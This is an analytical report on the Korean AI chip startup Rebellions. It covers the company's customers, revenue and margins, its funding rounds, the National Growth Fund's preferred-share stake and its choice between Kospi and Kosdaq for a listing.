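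The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026) reports that SK Telecom, Nvidia and Rebellions signed a memorandum of understanding on 9 November 2026. Such a memorandum usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy. The companies plan to use Nvidia's NVLink Fusion technology to connect Nvidia's GPUs with Rebellions' next chip, the Rebel R200, in SK Telecom's data centers. SK Telecom would then sell tokens over the internet to companies and public bodies, which wouldn't need to buy chips. In *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)*, 안, 박 and 권 (2026) quote SK Telecom's chief technology officer as saying there is a very high barrier to selling NPUs to ordinary businesses and expecting them to build and run their own data centers.

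That arrangement could help Rebellions reach customers that would never install an unfamiliar chip. But under it, Rebellions would sell its hardware only to SK Telecom, however many organizations bought the tokens, and SK Telecom could switch work to the Nvidia GPUs in the same building.

KT Cloud already sells cloud services that run on ATOM. Customers pay KT Cloud, and Rebellions earns money when KT Cloud buys chips or, if their contract provides for it, from a share of the fees. Purchase volumes are not public, so the service could run on chips from one early purchase or from several. KB Financial is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 Rebellions announced that it would work with the group on AI infrastructure, in what ZDNet Korea called the first use there of a Korean NPU, according to a headline carried with 전's August article. Such cooperation can begin with a bank testing a few servers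 for months before deciding whether to buy more.

The public CCTV project is closer to an ordinary sale. Rebellions said in August that it would supply ATOM-Max servers to surveillance centers run by South Gyeongsang Province and the city of Ulsan. The centers will use a 30-billion-parameter model to check camera footage for fires and suspicious activity and describe in Korean what is happening. Nam doesn't say how many servers Rebellions will supply. DeepX is also working on projects to convert public surveillance in both places, so Rebellions doesn't have that market to itself.

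The agreement with ai& is the only one in the table that specifies a number of machines. At the assumed $200,000 per server, the planned 100 racks of four servers would bring in $80 million, or about 114 billion won, more than three times Rebellions' revenue in 2025. Only the first batch deserves much weight until ai& orders the rest. FuriosaAI's announcement of a data center project in Sweden is easier to assess because it separates a first phase of 1,800 accelerators from a planned total of more than 8,800.

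Rebellions' 2025 revenue also looks small for a company that says hundreds of its racks are in use. If 200 racks had accounted for all of its sales that year, they would have brought in an average of 160 million won (about $112,000) each, which is low for a full rack of AI servers. Rebellions may have sold many of the racks in other years, each rack may hold only a few cards, or some customers may be testing equipment they haven't bought.

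### How investors test the revenue

Investors in Korea have good reason to distrust sales forecasts from newly listed technology companies. When the chip designer Qualitas Semiconductor listed, it forecast 2025 revenue of 38.65 billion won and an operating profit of 9.87 billion won. Its actual revenue was 5.35 billion won, 13.8 percent of the forecast, and it lost 24.47 billion won, according to IB Tomato's *기술특례 기업, 빗나간 흑자 전망에 주주는 증자 부담까지* (2026). The article describes other companies that missed their forecasts and had to sell more shares or convertible bonds, which diluted the investors who had bought at the IPO. Investors will therefore give Rebellions more credit for equipment it has delivered and been paid for than for a list of partners.

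A company can normally count revenue from a server only after the customer has taken control of it. In July, 이 described Rebellions as selling Rebel100 systems, but Wang reported that shipments had yet to start, so any sales by then would not normally have counted as revenue. If Rebellions delivers most of its first Rebel100 systems in the last weeks of 2026, much of the year's revenue will come from one quarter. An investor would want to see how much of that revenue customers had paid by the spring, and whether revenue held up in the next quarter.

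A first purchase may come from a research budget, but a repeat order usually means that the customer's engineers were satisfied. Rebellions answers doubts about trials by pointing to SK Telecom, where it says its chips have gone beyond testing and run reliably in widely used services. The expansion from one service to four supports this. But SK Telecom pools its NPUs across services, as 권 reports, so it can add a service without buying another chip. A series of purchase orders from the same customer would settle the matter, preferably one that began with ATOM and then paid for Rebel100.

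Rebellions could come to depend on one customer for most of its revenue, which would make losing that customer much more damaging. If ai& took 100 racks in a single year and all other sales stayed at 32 billion won, it would account for 78 percent of revenue (114 billion of 146 billion won). Under K-IFRS, a company that is listed or preparing to list must disclose any customer that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, though it may leave out the name. Rebellions says it will widen its supply to finance, telecommunications and the public sector. That would reduce its dependence on any one industry, but these customers tend to buy in bursts, and a single large rack order could still dominate a year's results.

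**Gross margin** is the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold. If a $200,000 server costs Rebellions $140,000 in chips, memory, processors and assembly, the margin is 30 percent. Selling whole racks increases revenue quickly, but part of the price goes to suppliers such as AMD, so gross profit can grow more slowly than revenue. At a 30 percent margin, the full ai& plan would yield about 34 billion won of gross profit, and a company with 150 billion won of annual operating expenses would need 500 billion won of revenue to break even, almost 16 times Rebellions' 2025 revenue.

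Park wants to limit costs by not building everything in-house. 안 and colleagues report his estimate that copying Nvidia's connection technology, switches and rack systems would take three to four years and enormous capital. Using Nvidia's designs and supply chain should save Rebellions development money, but Nvidia will presumably charge for its part of each system, so gross margin could rise or fall.

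**Sales to shareholders.** KT, the parent of KT Cloud, is a shareholder in Rebellions, as is SK Telecom. KT led the company's $124 million funding round in January 2024, according to the research firm Sacra. KB Securities, an early investor and IPO underwriter, belongs to the same group as KB Financial. A shareholder can gain more from a higher valuation than it loses by overpaying for some servers, which gives it a reason to buy that an ordinary customer doesn't have. An underwriter's group also has an interest in the offering's success.

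Shareholder ties do not in themselves make the sales artificial. SK Telecom would annoy its own subscribers if call summaries failed, and it still uses GPUs where it needs them. Its chief technology officer argued in November that Korean companies have to prove domestic chips in real data centers before they can sell services abroad. On this view, shareholders are serving as the necessary first customers. Investors can tell real sales from artificial ones by comparing prices, payment terms and margins on sales to shareholders with those on sales to other customers.

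The accounts will provide only some of the figures needed for that comparison. K-IFRS requires a company to disclose transactions with related parties, which include shareholders with significant influence, normally those with at least 20 percent of the votes. The SK companies together held roughly a quarter of Rebellions before later funding rounds diluted their stake, and KT may own too little to count as a related party. An investor should therefore ask for sales figures for all shareholders and their subsidiaries, whether or not Rebellions classifies them as related parties.

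In October 2026 Rebellions itself invested in CCK Solution, a Korean company that makes AI software for accounting and finance, and the two companies plan to sell that software with Rebellions' chips to banks and public bodies, according to 이데일리's *CCK솔루션, 리벨리온 투자 유치…‘국산 AI 풀스택’으로 금융·공공 공략* (2026). This could be a sensible way to reach new customers. But if CCK Solution used the investment to buy Rebellions' chips, Rebellions would be paying for its own revenue. Sales to a bank that pays for both products would be much more convincing.

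**Public procurement.** In the July interview with CNBC, Park said investors favored the Korean market because Rebellions fitted well with the government's large AI project, which Park called one of the world's biggest investments in AI infrastructure. State demand can give a young supplier the operating record that private buyers ask for, but it can disappear with a new budget or a change of government. A city that has equipped its CCTV center may also not need more servers for years. The state also invests in Rebellions through the National Growth Fund, so some of the doubts about sales to shareholders apply to public contracts too.

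Sales abroad would answer several of these doubts, since foreign buyers have no duty to support Korean industry. A science ministry official at the November signing said it was important for the cooperation to produce visible results in overseas markets. In August, Rebellions formed a partnership with Callosum, a British AI infrastructure startup, to pursue customers in Europe, according to 이데일리. The partnership gives Rebellions a way into that market but is not an order, so ai&'s first racks are the nearest test of whether a customer with no apparent tie to Rebellions or the Korean state will pay for Rebel100 and then buy more.

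## Raising private money and taking the state as a shareholder

Rebellions has paid for its chips mostly with investors' money. It has raised about 1.3 trillion won since 2020, roughly 40 times its 2025 revenue. Almost half of the money came from one round in March 2026, which also made the South Korean state a shareholder.

### The funding rounds

Startups usually raise money in rounds, named Series A, B, C and so on, and negotiate a new share price in each. The won amounts below come from the Asia Business Daily's *640 Billion Won in Combined Policy and Private Funding*, which includes an interview with Rebellions' chief financial officer, Shin Sungkyue.

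| Round | Date | Amount | Lead or notable investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | Before 2024 | 92 billion won | Mirae Asset took part | – |
| Series B | From January 2024 | 185 billion won | KT | 880 billion won, without Sapeon |
| Series C | September 2025 | $250 million (350 billion won) | Kindred Ventures and Top Tier Capital Partners took part | $1.4 billion (about 2 trillion won) |
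| Pre-IPO | March 2026 | $400 million or 640 billion won | Mirae Asset, National Growth Fund | $2.34 billion or 3.4 trillion won |

KT led a $124 million investment in January 2024, worth about 165 billion won at the time, so the Series B total probably includes money that others added later. Digital Today dates the Series C to November 2025 instead of September. Both dates may be right, because the round could have had a first closing in September and been completed two months later. A headline carried with Wowtale's *Rebellions Raises $424M in Pre-IPO Round as First Direct Investment* (2026) links the two Silicon Valley firms in the table to the round's completion.

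Rebellions' valuation has risen quickly, in large part because investors added cash. The valuation of 880 billion won for Rebellions alone corresponds to about 1.25 trillion won for Rebellions and Sapeon together, at the 2.4-to-1 ratio they agreed for their merger. By March 2026 the valuation was 2.15 trillion won higher. If each valuation includes the money from its own round, 990 billion won of that increase is cash from investors, and the other 1.16 trillion won reflects their higher opinion of the business.

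### Why reports of the last round differ

On 30 March 2026 Rebellions announced that it had raised $400 million at a valuation of about $2.34 billion, Reuters reported. Other reports that week put the amount raised at 640 billion won and the valuation at 3.4 trillion won. The exchange rate can't explain the difference in the amount raised, because $400 million equals 640 billion won only at 1,600 won per dollar, while Wowtale used a rate of about 1,508 and Lee, a reporter at the Herald group, used about 1,527.

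The better explanation is probably that the dollar figure covers the three main investors and the won figure covers the whole round. The National Growth Fund put in 250 billion won, the state-owned Korea Development Bank 50 billion and the financial group Mirae Asset 300 billion, for a total of 600 billion won, or $398 million at Wowtale's rate. Existing shareholders then added 40 billion won by using their pre-emptive rights, which allow them to buy part of any new issue. The 600 billion won total also matches the financing plan described in MLex's *South Korea to make direct investment in AI chip developer Rebellions* (2026).

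The valuations of $2.34 billion and 3.4 trillion won are harder to reconcile. In September, *비투엔, 130억 출자 리벨리온 몸값 3.4조…사업 협력 확대* (양, 2026) equated them, which implies 1,453 won per dollar. At Wowtale's rate, 3.4 trillion won is only $2.25 billion. Rebellions may have used the exchange rate from an earlier date, perhaps when the investors agreed on the price, but that is a guess. The gap is too small to be explained by one figure including the new cash and the other excluding it. Reports of about 3 trillion won could be rounded or refer to the company's value before the investment, which would have been 2.76 trillion won.

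Mirae's contribution is also uncertain. The Asia Business Daily's *Mirae Asset Venture Investment Leads Rebellions' 640 Billion Won Pre-IPO Round* put it at 120 billion won, less than half the figure in other reports. Mirae may have brought in partners for the rest. One candidate is NH NongHyup Capital, which announced a 5 billion won investment two weeks after the round, according to the Asia Business Daily's *NH NongHyup Capital Invests 5 Billion Won in AI Semiconductor Company "Rebellions"*. Another is the data company B2EN, which reportedly invested 13 billion won.

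### Who owns the company

Rebellions has investors from eight countries. techsoda1's *南韓AI晶片新創Rebellions募資4億美元,推進IPO與全球市場擴展* lists Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, KT, the British chip designer Arm and Wa'ed Ventures, owned by the oil company Saudi Aramco. The stakes below are estimates. For the March 2026 investors, each stake is the amount invested divided by 3.4 trillion won.

| Shareholder | How it acquired shares | Estimated stake |
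|---|---|---|
| Founders and managers | Founding shares | Largest holders at the 2024 merger |
| SK Telecom, SK Hynix and SK Square | Owned most of Sapeon | About 17% together |
| Mirae Asset | Series A onward | 3.5% to 9% from the last round, plus earlier shares |
| National Growth Fund | March 2026 round | About 7% |
| Korea Development Bank | March 2026 round | About 1.5% from that round |
| KT | Invested 66.5 billion won before the merger | Unknown |
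| Samsung, Arm, Wa'ed Ventures, KB Securities | Various rounds | Unknown |

The SK figure assumes that the three companies bought no new shares after the merger. They started with roughly a quarter of the combined company, and the two later rounds would have diluted every existing stake by about a third, including the founders'. The merger terms were meant to keep the founders as the largest shareholders, and the IPO registration statement will show whether they still are.

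### What a pre-IPO round gives each side

A pre-IPO round gives a company cash and a recent share price that its underwriters can cite. It may also bring in investors whose names reassure the public. Pre-IPO investors hope to buy below the eventual offer price and sell within a year or two, while early backers usually wait much longer. They risk the listing going badly or never happening, so they usually ask for protection.

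The National Growth Fund got that protection by buying redeemable convertible preferred shares, according to the Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Makes Direct Investment of 250 Billion Won*. The same newspaper's *Startups Laugh and Cry Over the 'RCPS Dilemma'* reports that preferred shares make up 67 percent of Korean venture investments.

Many contracts lower the price at which these shares convert into ordinary ones if the company later sells shares at a lower price. If Rebellions had 100 million shares, worth 34,000 won each at the March valuation, the fund's 250 billion won would convert into about 7.4 million shares. If Rebellions then listed at 24,000 won and the conversion price fell to match, the fund would receive about 10.4 million shares, still worth 250 billion won, and the other shareholders would bear the loss. This clause gives founders a reason to delay listing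 in a weak market.

The right to redeem the shares for cash does the opposite, because the holder can usually use it from an agreed date and receive interest. At an assumed 5 percent a year, the fund's claim would reach 289 billion won after three years, about nine times Rebellions' 2025 revenue. A listing removes the problem if the holder converts. However, Korean law generally allows a company to redeem shares only out of distributable profits, so the right is of little use against a company that has never made any.

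Investors often add a deadline for this reason. If the company misses it, they may be able to force a sale of the business or make the founders buy their shares. Such promises can put a founder's own money at risk. The Asia Business Daily's *Urbanbase vs. Shinhan Capital* describes how Shinhan Capital bought about 500 million won of redeemable convertible preferred shares in the startup Urbanbase, under a contract that gave it a put option, a right to sell the shares back. A court held Urbanbase's former chief executive personally liable for the whole investment, although the company was in court-supervised rehabilitation. The former chief executive appealed.

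The reported terms of the fund's stake in Rebellions don't include a conversion price, redemption date or listing deadline. The stake does come with a redemption right, which the fund's other investments don't necessarily have. In August 2026 the fund agreed to buy convertible preferred shares in the robot maker Wonik Robotics, according to *국민성장펀드, 원익로보틱스 1500억 지분투자…피지컬AI 키운다* (도, 2026). Shares of that type normally can't be redeemed. Rebellions' accounts may give more detail about its terms with the fund. According to Samil PwC's *2025년 재무제표에 대한 중점심사 회계이슈 사전예고* (2025), Korea's financial supervisor chose agreements with investors, including early redemption rights, as one of four issues to check in companies' 2025 accounts.

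So far the new money seems to have reduced the pressure to list. Shin told the Asia Business Daily in April that Rebellions had meant to go public right away, but that the investment had given it a base for further growth and it would now aim for 2027. In July, ETNews reported that FuriosaAI and DeepX were also choosing to raise private money, build up production and customers, and list later at a higher valuation. There could still be a listing deadline in 2027 or 2028. Early backers also have a reason to push for a listing, because venture funds have to return money to their investors within a fixed number of years.

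### How the National Growth Fund works

The government launched the National Growth Fund in December 2025 as a five-year, 150 trillion won program. Half the money comes from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private sources (Financial Services Commission, 2025, *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy*). The plan assigned 15 trillion won to direct stakes in companies, 35 trillion to investment through other funds, 50 trillion to infrastructure and 50 trillion to low-interest loans. In July 2026 the government decided to expand the total to 200 trillion won and raise direct stakes from 3 trillion to 5 trillion won a year (박 and 김, 2026, *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원*). By early December the fund had approved more than 32 trillion won (박, 2026, *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화*).

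The fund borrows half its money by issuing bonds, which it must repay even if its investments fail. The Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025) provides for 1 trillion won from the 2026 budget to absorb losses first, which is meant to encourage private investors. Losing the whole stake in Rebellions would use up a quarter of that sum, if the budget money covers it, but only 1.7 percent of the original allocation for direct stakes. The state can afford to lose this investment, but if many like it failed at once, taxpayers would bear some of the losses through the guarantee.

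Each proposal goes through an investment committee and a fund management committee. A third committee, of outside experts, advises on strategy but has no role in individual investments. The Korea Development Bank hosts the fund's secretariat, so it helps run the fund as well as investing alongside it. On 26 March 2026, the fund management committee approved the stake in Rebellions, the fund's first direct investment in a company. The money was for mass production of Rebel100 and development of the next chip. Rebellions then aimed to expand Rebel100 production by July, but apparently missed that target.

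Less than three weeks after the approval, the Financial Services Commission criticized how the fund found companies. The commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) explains that the Korea Development Bank and big financial groups were finding most candidates and tended to study a company's finances more closely than its technology. The commission planned to bring in venture capital and private equity firms. Rebellions was chosen under the older system, where its record of raising money probably helped.

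The investment is part of a policy the government calls "K-Nvidia". In March officials promised 50 trillion won for AI and chips over five years, including 10 trillion in 2026, and set a goal of five AI chip unicorns by 2030, according to SK텔레콤's *SKT-과기부, 국산 NPU 활용 현장 점검* (2026).

### The case for a state-backed chip company

The security argument starts with Korea's dependence on Nvidia. A foreign supplier can serve larger customers first, and a foreign government can restrict exports. Gordon describes countries outside the United States and China looking for protection against both risks, an aim usually called "sovereign AI". Korea is strong in memory but weak in chip design, with only about 1 percent of the world's fabless business, according to Samil PwC's *K-팹리스일병구하기* (2025). Private investors alone may not correct this weakness, because the benefit of a secure supply goes to the whole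 country and they can't charge for it.

Rebellions would reduce Korea's dependence on foreign technology but not end it. Samsung produces the chip and its memory, but RebelServer also needs AMD processors, and SK Telecom's planned system for the next Rebellions chip uses Nvidia's connection technology. An export ban could therefore still stop some of these systems from being built. But a domestic AI accelerator would solve the hardest part of the problem, because an ordinary server processor is easier to replace.

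Park argues that support should be concentrated on a single company because AI needs enormous amounts of capital and talent. Park told Gordon that the government's view was "We need one champion", and that it had asked Samsung and SK Hynix to help and SK Telecom and KT to become customers. Backing one company also spreads development costs over more chips. If a chip costs 300 billion won to develop and Korean buyers want 30,000 of them, a single company has to recover 10 million won of development cost per chip. If three companies each develop their own chip and split the market equally, each has to recover 30 million won per chip.

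Since March the government has also backed a second chip company, which doesn't fit the one-champion account. In May the fund approved an investment in FuriosaAI, which the Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI* put at more than three times the fund's stake in Rebellions. The state-owned Export-Import Bank of Korea added 20 billion won in June, according to 문's *수은, 퓨리오사AI에 200억 직접투자...첫 벤처기업 지분투자* (2026). Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026) uses the plural, and a goal of five unicorns is hard to reconcile with a single champion. Backing two companies costs more, but it gives the state a fallback if one chip fails and gives customers a second Korean option.

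The help from large shareholders is more specific to Rebellions. Samsung has a reason to support a company that orders chips from its foundry, and SK Hynix could supply memory. Park's claim that these backers make Rebellions "more powerful compared to any other player in the United States" goes too far, since Samsung and SK Hynix also want Nvidia's business and have much more to gain from it. Cash may be the more dependable advantage. Shin said the new money allows Rebellions to buy high-bandwidth memory and servers in advance, which matters when larger buyers are competing for the same parts. Shin also described a "K-certification effect", in which foreign investors trust a company more once the Korean government has chosen it.

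### Objections to the state's investment

One objection is that the fund's direct investment is too concentrated. Edaily reported on 30 November that the fund had approved 620 billion won for FuriosaAI and Rebellions in 2026, or 40.4 percent of its approved direct investment. That implies a total of about 1.53 trillion won, with 16 percent going to Rebellions. The two companies share most of their risks, including competition from Nvidia and a fall in AI spending, so owning both protects the fund less than owning two unrelated companies would.

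The figure leaves 370 billion won for FuriosaAI, far less than the 800 billion reported in May. The 800 billion may include other investors' money, as the 640 billion won for Rebellions does. If all of it came from the fund's direct investment budget, the two companies would receive about 53 percent of that budget.

Defenders can reply that 620 billion won is only 2 percent of what the fund has approved. Most of the rest is in loans, infrastructure and investment through other funds, and a new program of direct stakes will look concentrated after its first few large investments. This is a fair answer for 2026, but direct stakes are among the fund's riskiest investments, so it still matters that the 620 billion won is near 40 percent of direct investment. The objection will be stronger if the share is still that high once the program is investing 5 trillion won a year.

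Gordon raises the possibility that sovereign AI programs will produce less capable chips and models. A company with a protected home market has less reason to improve, and Korean users would get slower or more expensive services as a result. Supporters answer that new chip designers need early customers to find faults and develop software, and that no one would buy from them first without some encouragement. This is plausible, but supporters can use the same argument to excuse poor products indefinitely unless the support has an end date or depends on results. Rebellions is at least seeking customers with no obligation to Korea. The Next Web's *Rebellions closes $400M pre-IPO round at a $2.34B valuation* (2026) names Meta and xAI as American targets, and either could reject a weaker chip.

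The objection most relevant to the listing is that public money may be keeping the valuation high. A state fund that wants a national champion may accept a price that a purely financial investor would refuse. Its purchase can also raise valuations across the sector. In April, ETNews linked the fund's arrival to a broad revaluation of Korean AI chip startups, mentioning DeepX, HyperAccel and Mobilint at valuations of hundreds of billions of won. By November, Edaily was reporting doubts about whether the valuations of Rebellions and FuriosaAI could rise further.

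Private investors provided 340 billion of the round's 640 billion won, which suggests that the state did not set the price alone. Lee presents the existing shareholders' use of their pre-emptive rights as a sign of confidence, but they bought only 6 percent of the round. Mirae has owned shares since the Series A, so a higher price raises the value of its existing stake. A round led by an outside investor, with no state money, would be much better evidence of the company's value.

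The protections attached to preferred shares inflate the valuation too. The figure of 3.4 trillion won is calculated as if every share were worth the same, but a share with a redemption right is worth more than an ordinary one. If half the shares were ordinary and each was worth 10 percent less than a preferred share, the company would be worth 3.23 trillion won. IPO investors will be buying ordinary shares, so they may not accept the private price as a starting point.

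Finally, the state's roles can conflict. It owns part of Rebellions, buys its servers through local governments, and regulates the market on which the company wants to list. The Financial Services Commission both oversees the fund and proposes rules for public offerings. Rebellions will not necessarily get an easier review, but an approval would be more convincing if the people who manage the state's shares had no part in it. The commission has acknowledged that the fund needs stronger controls. In July it announced plans for separate committees on risk and on monitoring investments, to bring the fund up to the standard of the National Pension Service. The committees were not due to start until September, six months after the fund approved its stake in Rebellions.

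## Choosing a Korean market and passing the exchange's review

Before Rebellions applies for a preliminary listing review, it has to choose between Kospi, the Korea Exchange's main market, and Kosdaq, its market for smaller and technology companies. Rebellions preferred Kospi in July 2026, but two months later it was reportedly considering Kosdaq. Its valuation is high enough for both, so the decision depends mainly on which investors it wants and how the exchange would treat an unprofitable company.

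### The entry tests

An applicant has to pass at least one of several financial tests. The older tests are based on sales and profit, but newer ones are based on market value, so a company that investors value highly can list while it still makes a loss. The Kosdaq tests below come from the Korea Exchange (한국거래소) handbook for applicants, *2026 코스닥 상장심사 이해와 실무* (2026). The Kospi tests date from a 2021 revision. The last column uses Rebellions' 2025 revenue of 32 billion won and its March 2026 valuation of 3.4 trillion won, and assumes the company makes a loss.

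| Market | Test | Minimum | Rebellions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kospi | Sales and profit | 100 billion won of revenue, plus a profit test | Fails |
| Kospi | Value and sales | 200 billion won of value, 100 billion of revenue | Fails |
| Kospi | Value and profit | 200 billion won of value, 5 billion of pre-tax profit | Fails |
| Kospi | Value and equity | 500 billion won of value, 150 billion of equity | Depends on its preferred shares |
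| Kospi | Value alone | 1 trillion won | Passes |
| Kosdaq | Profit alone | 5 billion won before tax | Fails |
| Kosdaq | Value and sales | 30 billion won of value, 10 billion of revenue | Passes |
| Kosdaq | Equity alone | 25 billion won | Depends on its preferred shares |
| Kosdaq | Value alone | 100 billion won | Passes |

For these tests, market value is the offer price multiplied by the number of listed shares. During the Kosdaq review, the exchange uses the bottom of the planned price range, then checks again once the price is final. Rebellions' value would have to fall 71 percent from the March figure to miss Kospi's 1 trillion won test, and 97 percent to miss Kosdaq's test.

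Rebellions could find it harder to meet Kospi's equity requirement than its market-value requirement. Kospi requires every applicant to have at least 30 billion won of equity, whichever listing test it uses. Rebellions has raised about 1.3 trillion won, but if its accounts treat much of that as a liability because investors can redeem their preferred shares, its equity could be small or even negative. Those investors could fix this by converting their preferred shares to ordinary shares before the company applies. Kosdaq has no equity minimum for companies that qualify on market value alone.

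Preferred shares can also affect the profit tests. A 2025 amendment to the Kosdaq rules lets the exchange adjust an applicant's pre-tax profit for valuation losses on financial liabilities that are unrelated to the health of the business. This helps a company that has an operating profit but also a paper loss from its preferred shares. It would not help Rebellions if the company also has an operating loss.

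Kosdaq applicants must also have at least 500 small shareholders. A company worth more than 500 billion won can meet the rest of the share-distribution requirement by offering at least 10 percent of its shares and no fewer than 5 million. If Rebellions were worth 3.4 trillion won before the offering and sold only new shares, it would have to raise about 378 billion won, or 10 percent of its value of 3.778 trillion won after the offering. If small shareholders already owned a quarter of the company, it could offer 5 percent instead, or about 179 billion won. Small shareholders could already own that much, because for this purpose the exchange counts professional investors as small shareholders, however many shares they own, unless they belong to the controlling group.

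### What each market offers

Institutions and foreign investors are more important on Kospi than on Kosdaq, where individuals do most of the trading. A company that wants pension funds and overseas asset managers as long-term shareholders therefore usually prefers Kospi, which also has more prestige. Naver, Kakao and Celltrion all spent years on Kosdaq before moving to Kospi.

Rebellions would be more prominent on Kosdaq than on Kospi. Kosdaq was worth 489 trillion won in December 2025, according to the Financial Services Commission's announcement of its Kosdaq reforms (FSC, 2025). A company worth 3.4 trillion won would have made up 0.7 percent of that market, but only 0.1 percent of Kospi, which was roughly seven times as large.

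The choice of market affects which index Rebellions could join, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. The main indexes are the Kospi 200 and the Kosdaq 150. At its March valuation, Rebellions would be a strong candidate for the Kosdaq 150. It would probably have to wait for a regular review to join the Kospi 200, since early entry is for new listings that rank among the market's 50 largest companies. But much more money tracks the Kospi 200, so a small weight there could lead funds to buy more of its shares than a larger weight in the Kosdaq 150 would.

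The financial regulator plans to split Kosdaq into one segment for leading companies and another for the rest from January 2027, as 박 and 김 report. If Rebellions joined the upper segment, it might avoid some of the discount that investors apply to Kosdaq companies. But in July the regulator had not yet decided the entry criteria, and creating the segment will not necessarily change how institutions invest.

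### Why Rebellions may have reconsidered

Park told CNBC in July that Rebellions was leaning toward Kospi over Kosdaq, according to Newsquawk, a financial news service. Korean newspapers reported the same plan that month. On 17 September Maeil Business reported that Rebellions was considering Kosdaq after encouragement from the exchange. No decision had been reported by early December, and both markets remain possible until Rebellions files an application.

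The exchange has reasons to want Rebellions on Kosdaq. The market's 109 new listings in 2025 raised 2.5 trillion won, or about 23 billion won each. An offering of 378 billion won would equal 15 percent of that total. The regulator and the exchange are also trying to attract promising foreign companies, and 박 and 김 report that one American company had asked about listing on Kosdaq. Courting Silicon Valley companies would be awkward if Korea's best-known AI chip startup chose Kospi.

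The benefit to Rebellions is less clear. The exchange can offer attention and perhaps a place in the upper segment, but it must also review the application impartially. Encouragement from its officials would therefore be weak evidence that Rebellions will pass. A committee that includes outside experts in law, accounting and technology decides the outcome.

Rebellions' links to SK Telecom could raise questions on either market. The regulator plans to bar listed companies, in principle, from also listing their subsidiaries, because the parent's shareholders can lose out when its most valuable business trades separately. The exchange's 2025 guide to Kospi reviews also describes stricter checks on companies split off from a listed company. Rebellions' legal predecessor, Sapeon, began inside SK Telecom. But the SK companies now own only an estimated 17 percent of Rebellions, so the rules probably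 do not apply unless the exchange concludes that the SK companies control Rebellions.

### The technology evaluation and its exemption

In 2005, the exchange opened a special Kosdaq route for companies with strong technology but weak finances. Kim (2026) reports in *Number of Companies Listed on KOSDAQ Under the Technology Special Listing Category* that more than 300 companies had used it by September 2026 and had raised 8 trillion won, more than half of it for biotech. The financial minimum is only 1 billion won of equity or 9 billion won of market value.

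In return, the company has to show that its technology is good, normally by having two outside agencies grade it. One grade must be at least A and the other at least BBB. The agencies assess whether the technology works, how hard it is to copy, how big the market is and whether the company can manufacture and sell the product. The grades must be less than six months old when the company applies for its listing review.

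The evaluation adds time. MakinaRocks, an industrial AI company, received two A grades in November 2025 and passed its listing review in early March 2026, according to Asia Economy's *MakinaRocks Passes Preliminary KOSDAQ Listing Review...AI Company Begins IPO Journey*. The number of evaluation agencies has since fallen from 26 to 16, which could lengthen the wait.

Highly valued companies can skip some or all of the outside grading. The exchange introduced this change in April 2021, Song reported in *Exchange Simplifies Technology Special Approval Process for Unicorn Company Listings*. A company worth at least 500 billion won needs only one A grade. A company worth at least 1 trillion won needs no outside grade, but the exchange's own panel of experts still examines its technology.

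At 3.4 trillion won, Rebellions is well above the threshold for the full exemption. But it must also be eligible for the technology route, which is mainly for small and medium-sized companies. To count as one under Korean law, a company must have less than 500 billion won in total assets and meet other conditions. Rebellions raised about 990 billion won between September 2025 and March 2026, so it is probably now too large to qualify as one.

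A larger company can still qualify if its sales grew by an average of at least 20 percent over the last two financial years. Rebellions may well meet this condition, but its merger makes the calculation harder because Sapeon is the surviving legal entity. The Korea Exchange's handbook describes an applicant that calculated its sales growth from consolidated accounts, which include subsidiaries, when the rules called for the company's own accounts. The applicant turned out to be ineligible and withdrew.

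Rebellions may not need the technology route, because it could use Kosdaq's test based on value alone, which requires no outside evaluation.

| | Value alone | Technology route |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum market value | 100 billion won | 9 billion won, or 1 billion won of equity |
| Outside technology grades | None | Two, falling to none at 1 trillion won |
| Limits on company size or growth | None | Small company or fast-growing sales |
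| Period in which the largest shareholder's group can't sell | 6 months | 1 year |
| Grace period for large losses | 5 years | 3 years |

Under the rule in the last row, Kosdaq puts a company on a watch list if its pre-tax loss exceeds half its equity in two of the last three years. This is unlikely to affect Rebellions soon, because with 1 trillion won of equity, it would have to lose more than 500 billion won before tax in a year.

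The technology route has one advantage, which is that reviewers judge applicants largely on their technology and growth. On the value route, they can also hold a loss-making company to ordinary standards, including whether its profits are stable. The exemption from outside grading is therefore convenient for a company of Rebellions' size, but not a strong reason to choose Kosdaq over Kospi, which has no such evaluation.

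### The underwriters

A company hires its underwriters long before it applies. The lead underwriter investigates the business, handles the company's dealings with the exchange, and must later buy any unsold shares.

In July, 황 named JP Morgan as a manager of Rebellions' offering alongside Samsung Securities, the lead underwriter. JP Morgan's most obvious role is to find foreign investors, who matter more in an offering worth hundreds of billions of won than in a typical Korean offering.

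KB Securities, which replaced Korea Investment & Securities as co-manager in August, is an early investor in Rebellions. It already knows the company, but it also has a conflict of interest, because as a shareholder it benefits from a high offer price, while the investors it sells to want a low one. The exchange partly addresses this by restricting sales of shares that an underwriter bought in the six months before the application, but the rule doesn't cover shares bought earlier.

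Kosdaq underwriters also have to buy 3 percent of the offered shares at the offer price and hold them for three months, which gives them a stake in how the shares perform. But the requirement is capped at 1 billion won, which is less than 0.3 percent of a 378 billion won offering and too little to have much influence on a large brokerage.

### The Dnotitia case

Rebellions changed underwriters because Korea Investment & Securities had taken on Dnotitia's planned listing in early 2026. Dnotitia's chief executive and two colleagues face charges of leaking technology, including an AI chip's architecture and source code, while they worked at Sapeon. The charges include violations of the law that protects industrial technology.

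The allegations remain unproven. The three defendants were still on trial in mid-August, according to 전, whose report does not include their response to the charges. An industry source told 전 that the main reason for the change was concern within Rebellions about legal risk.

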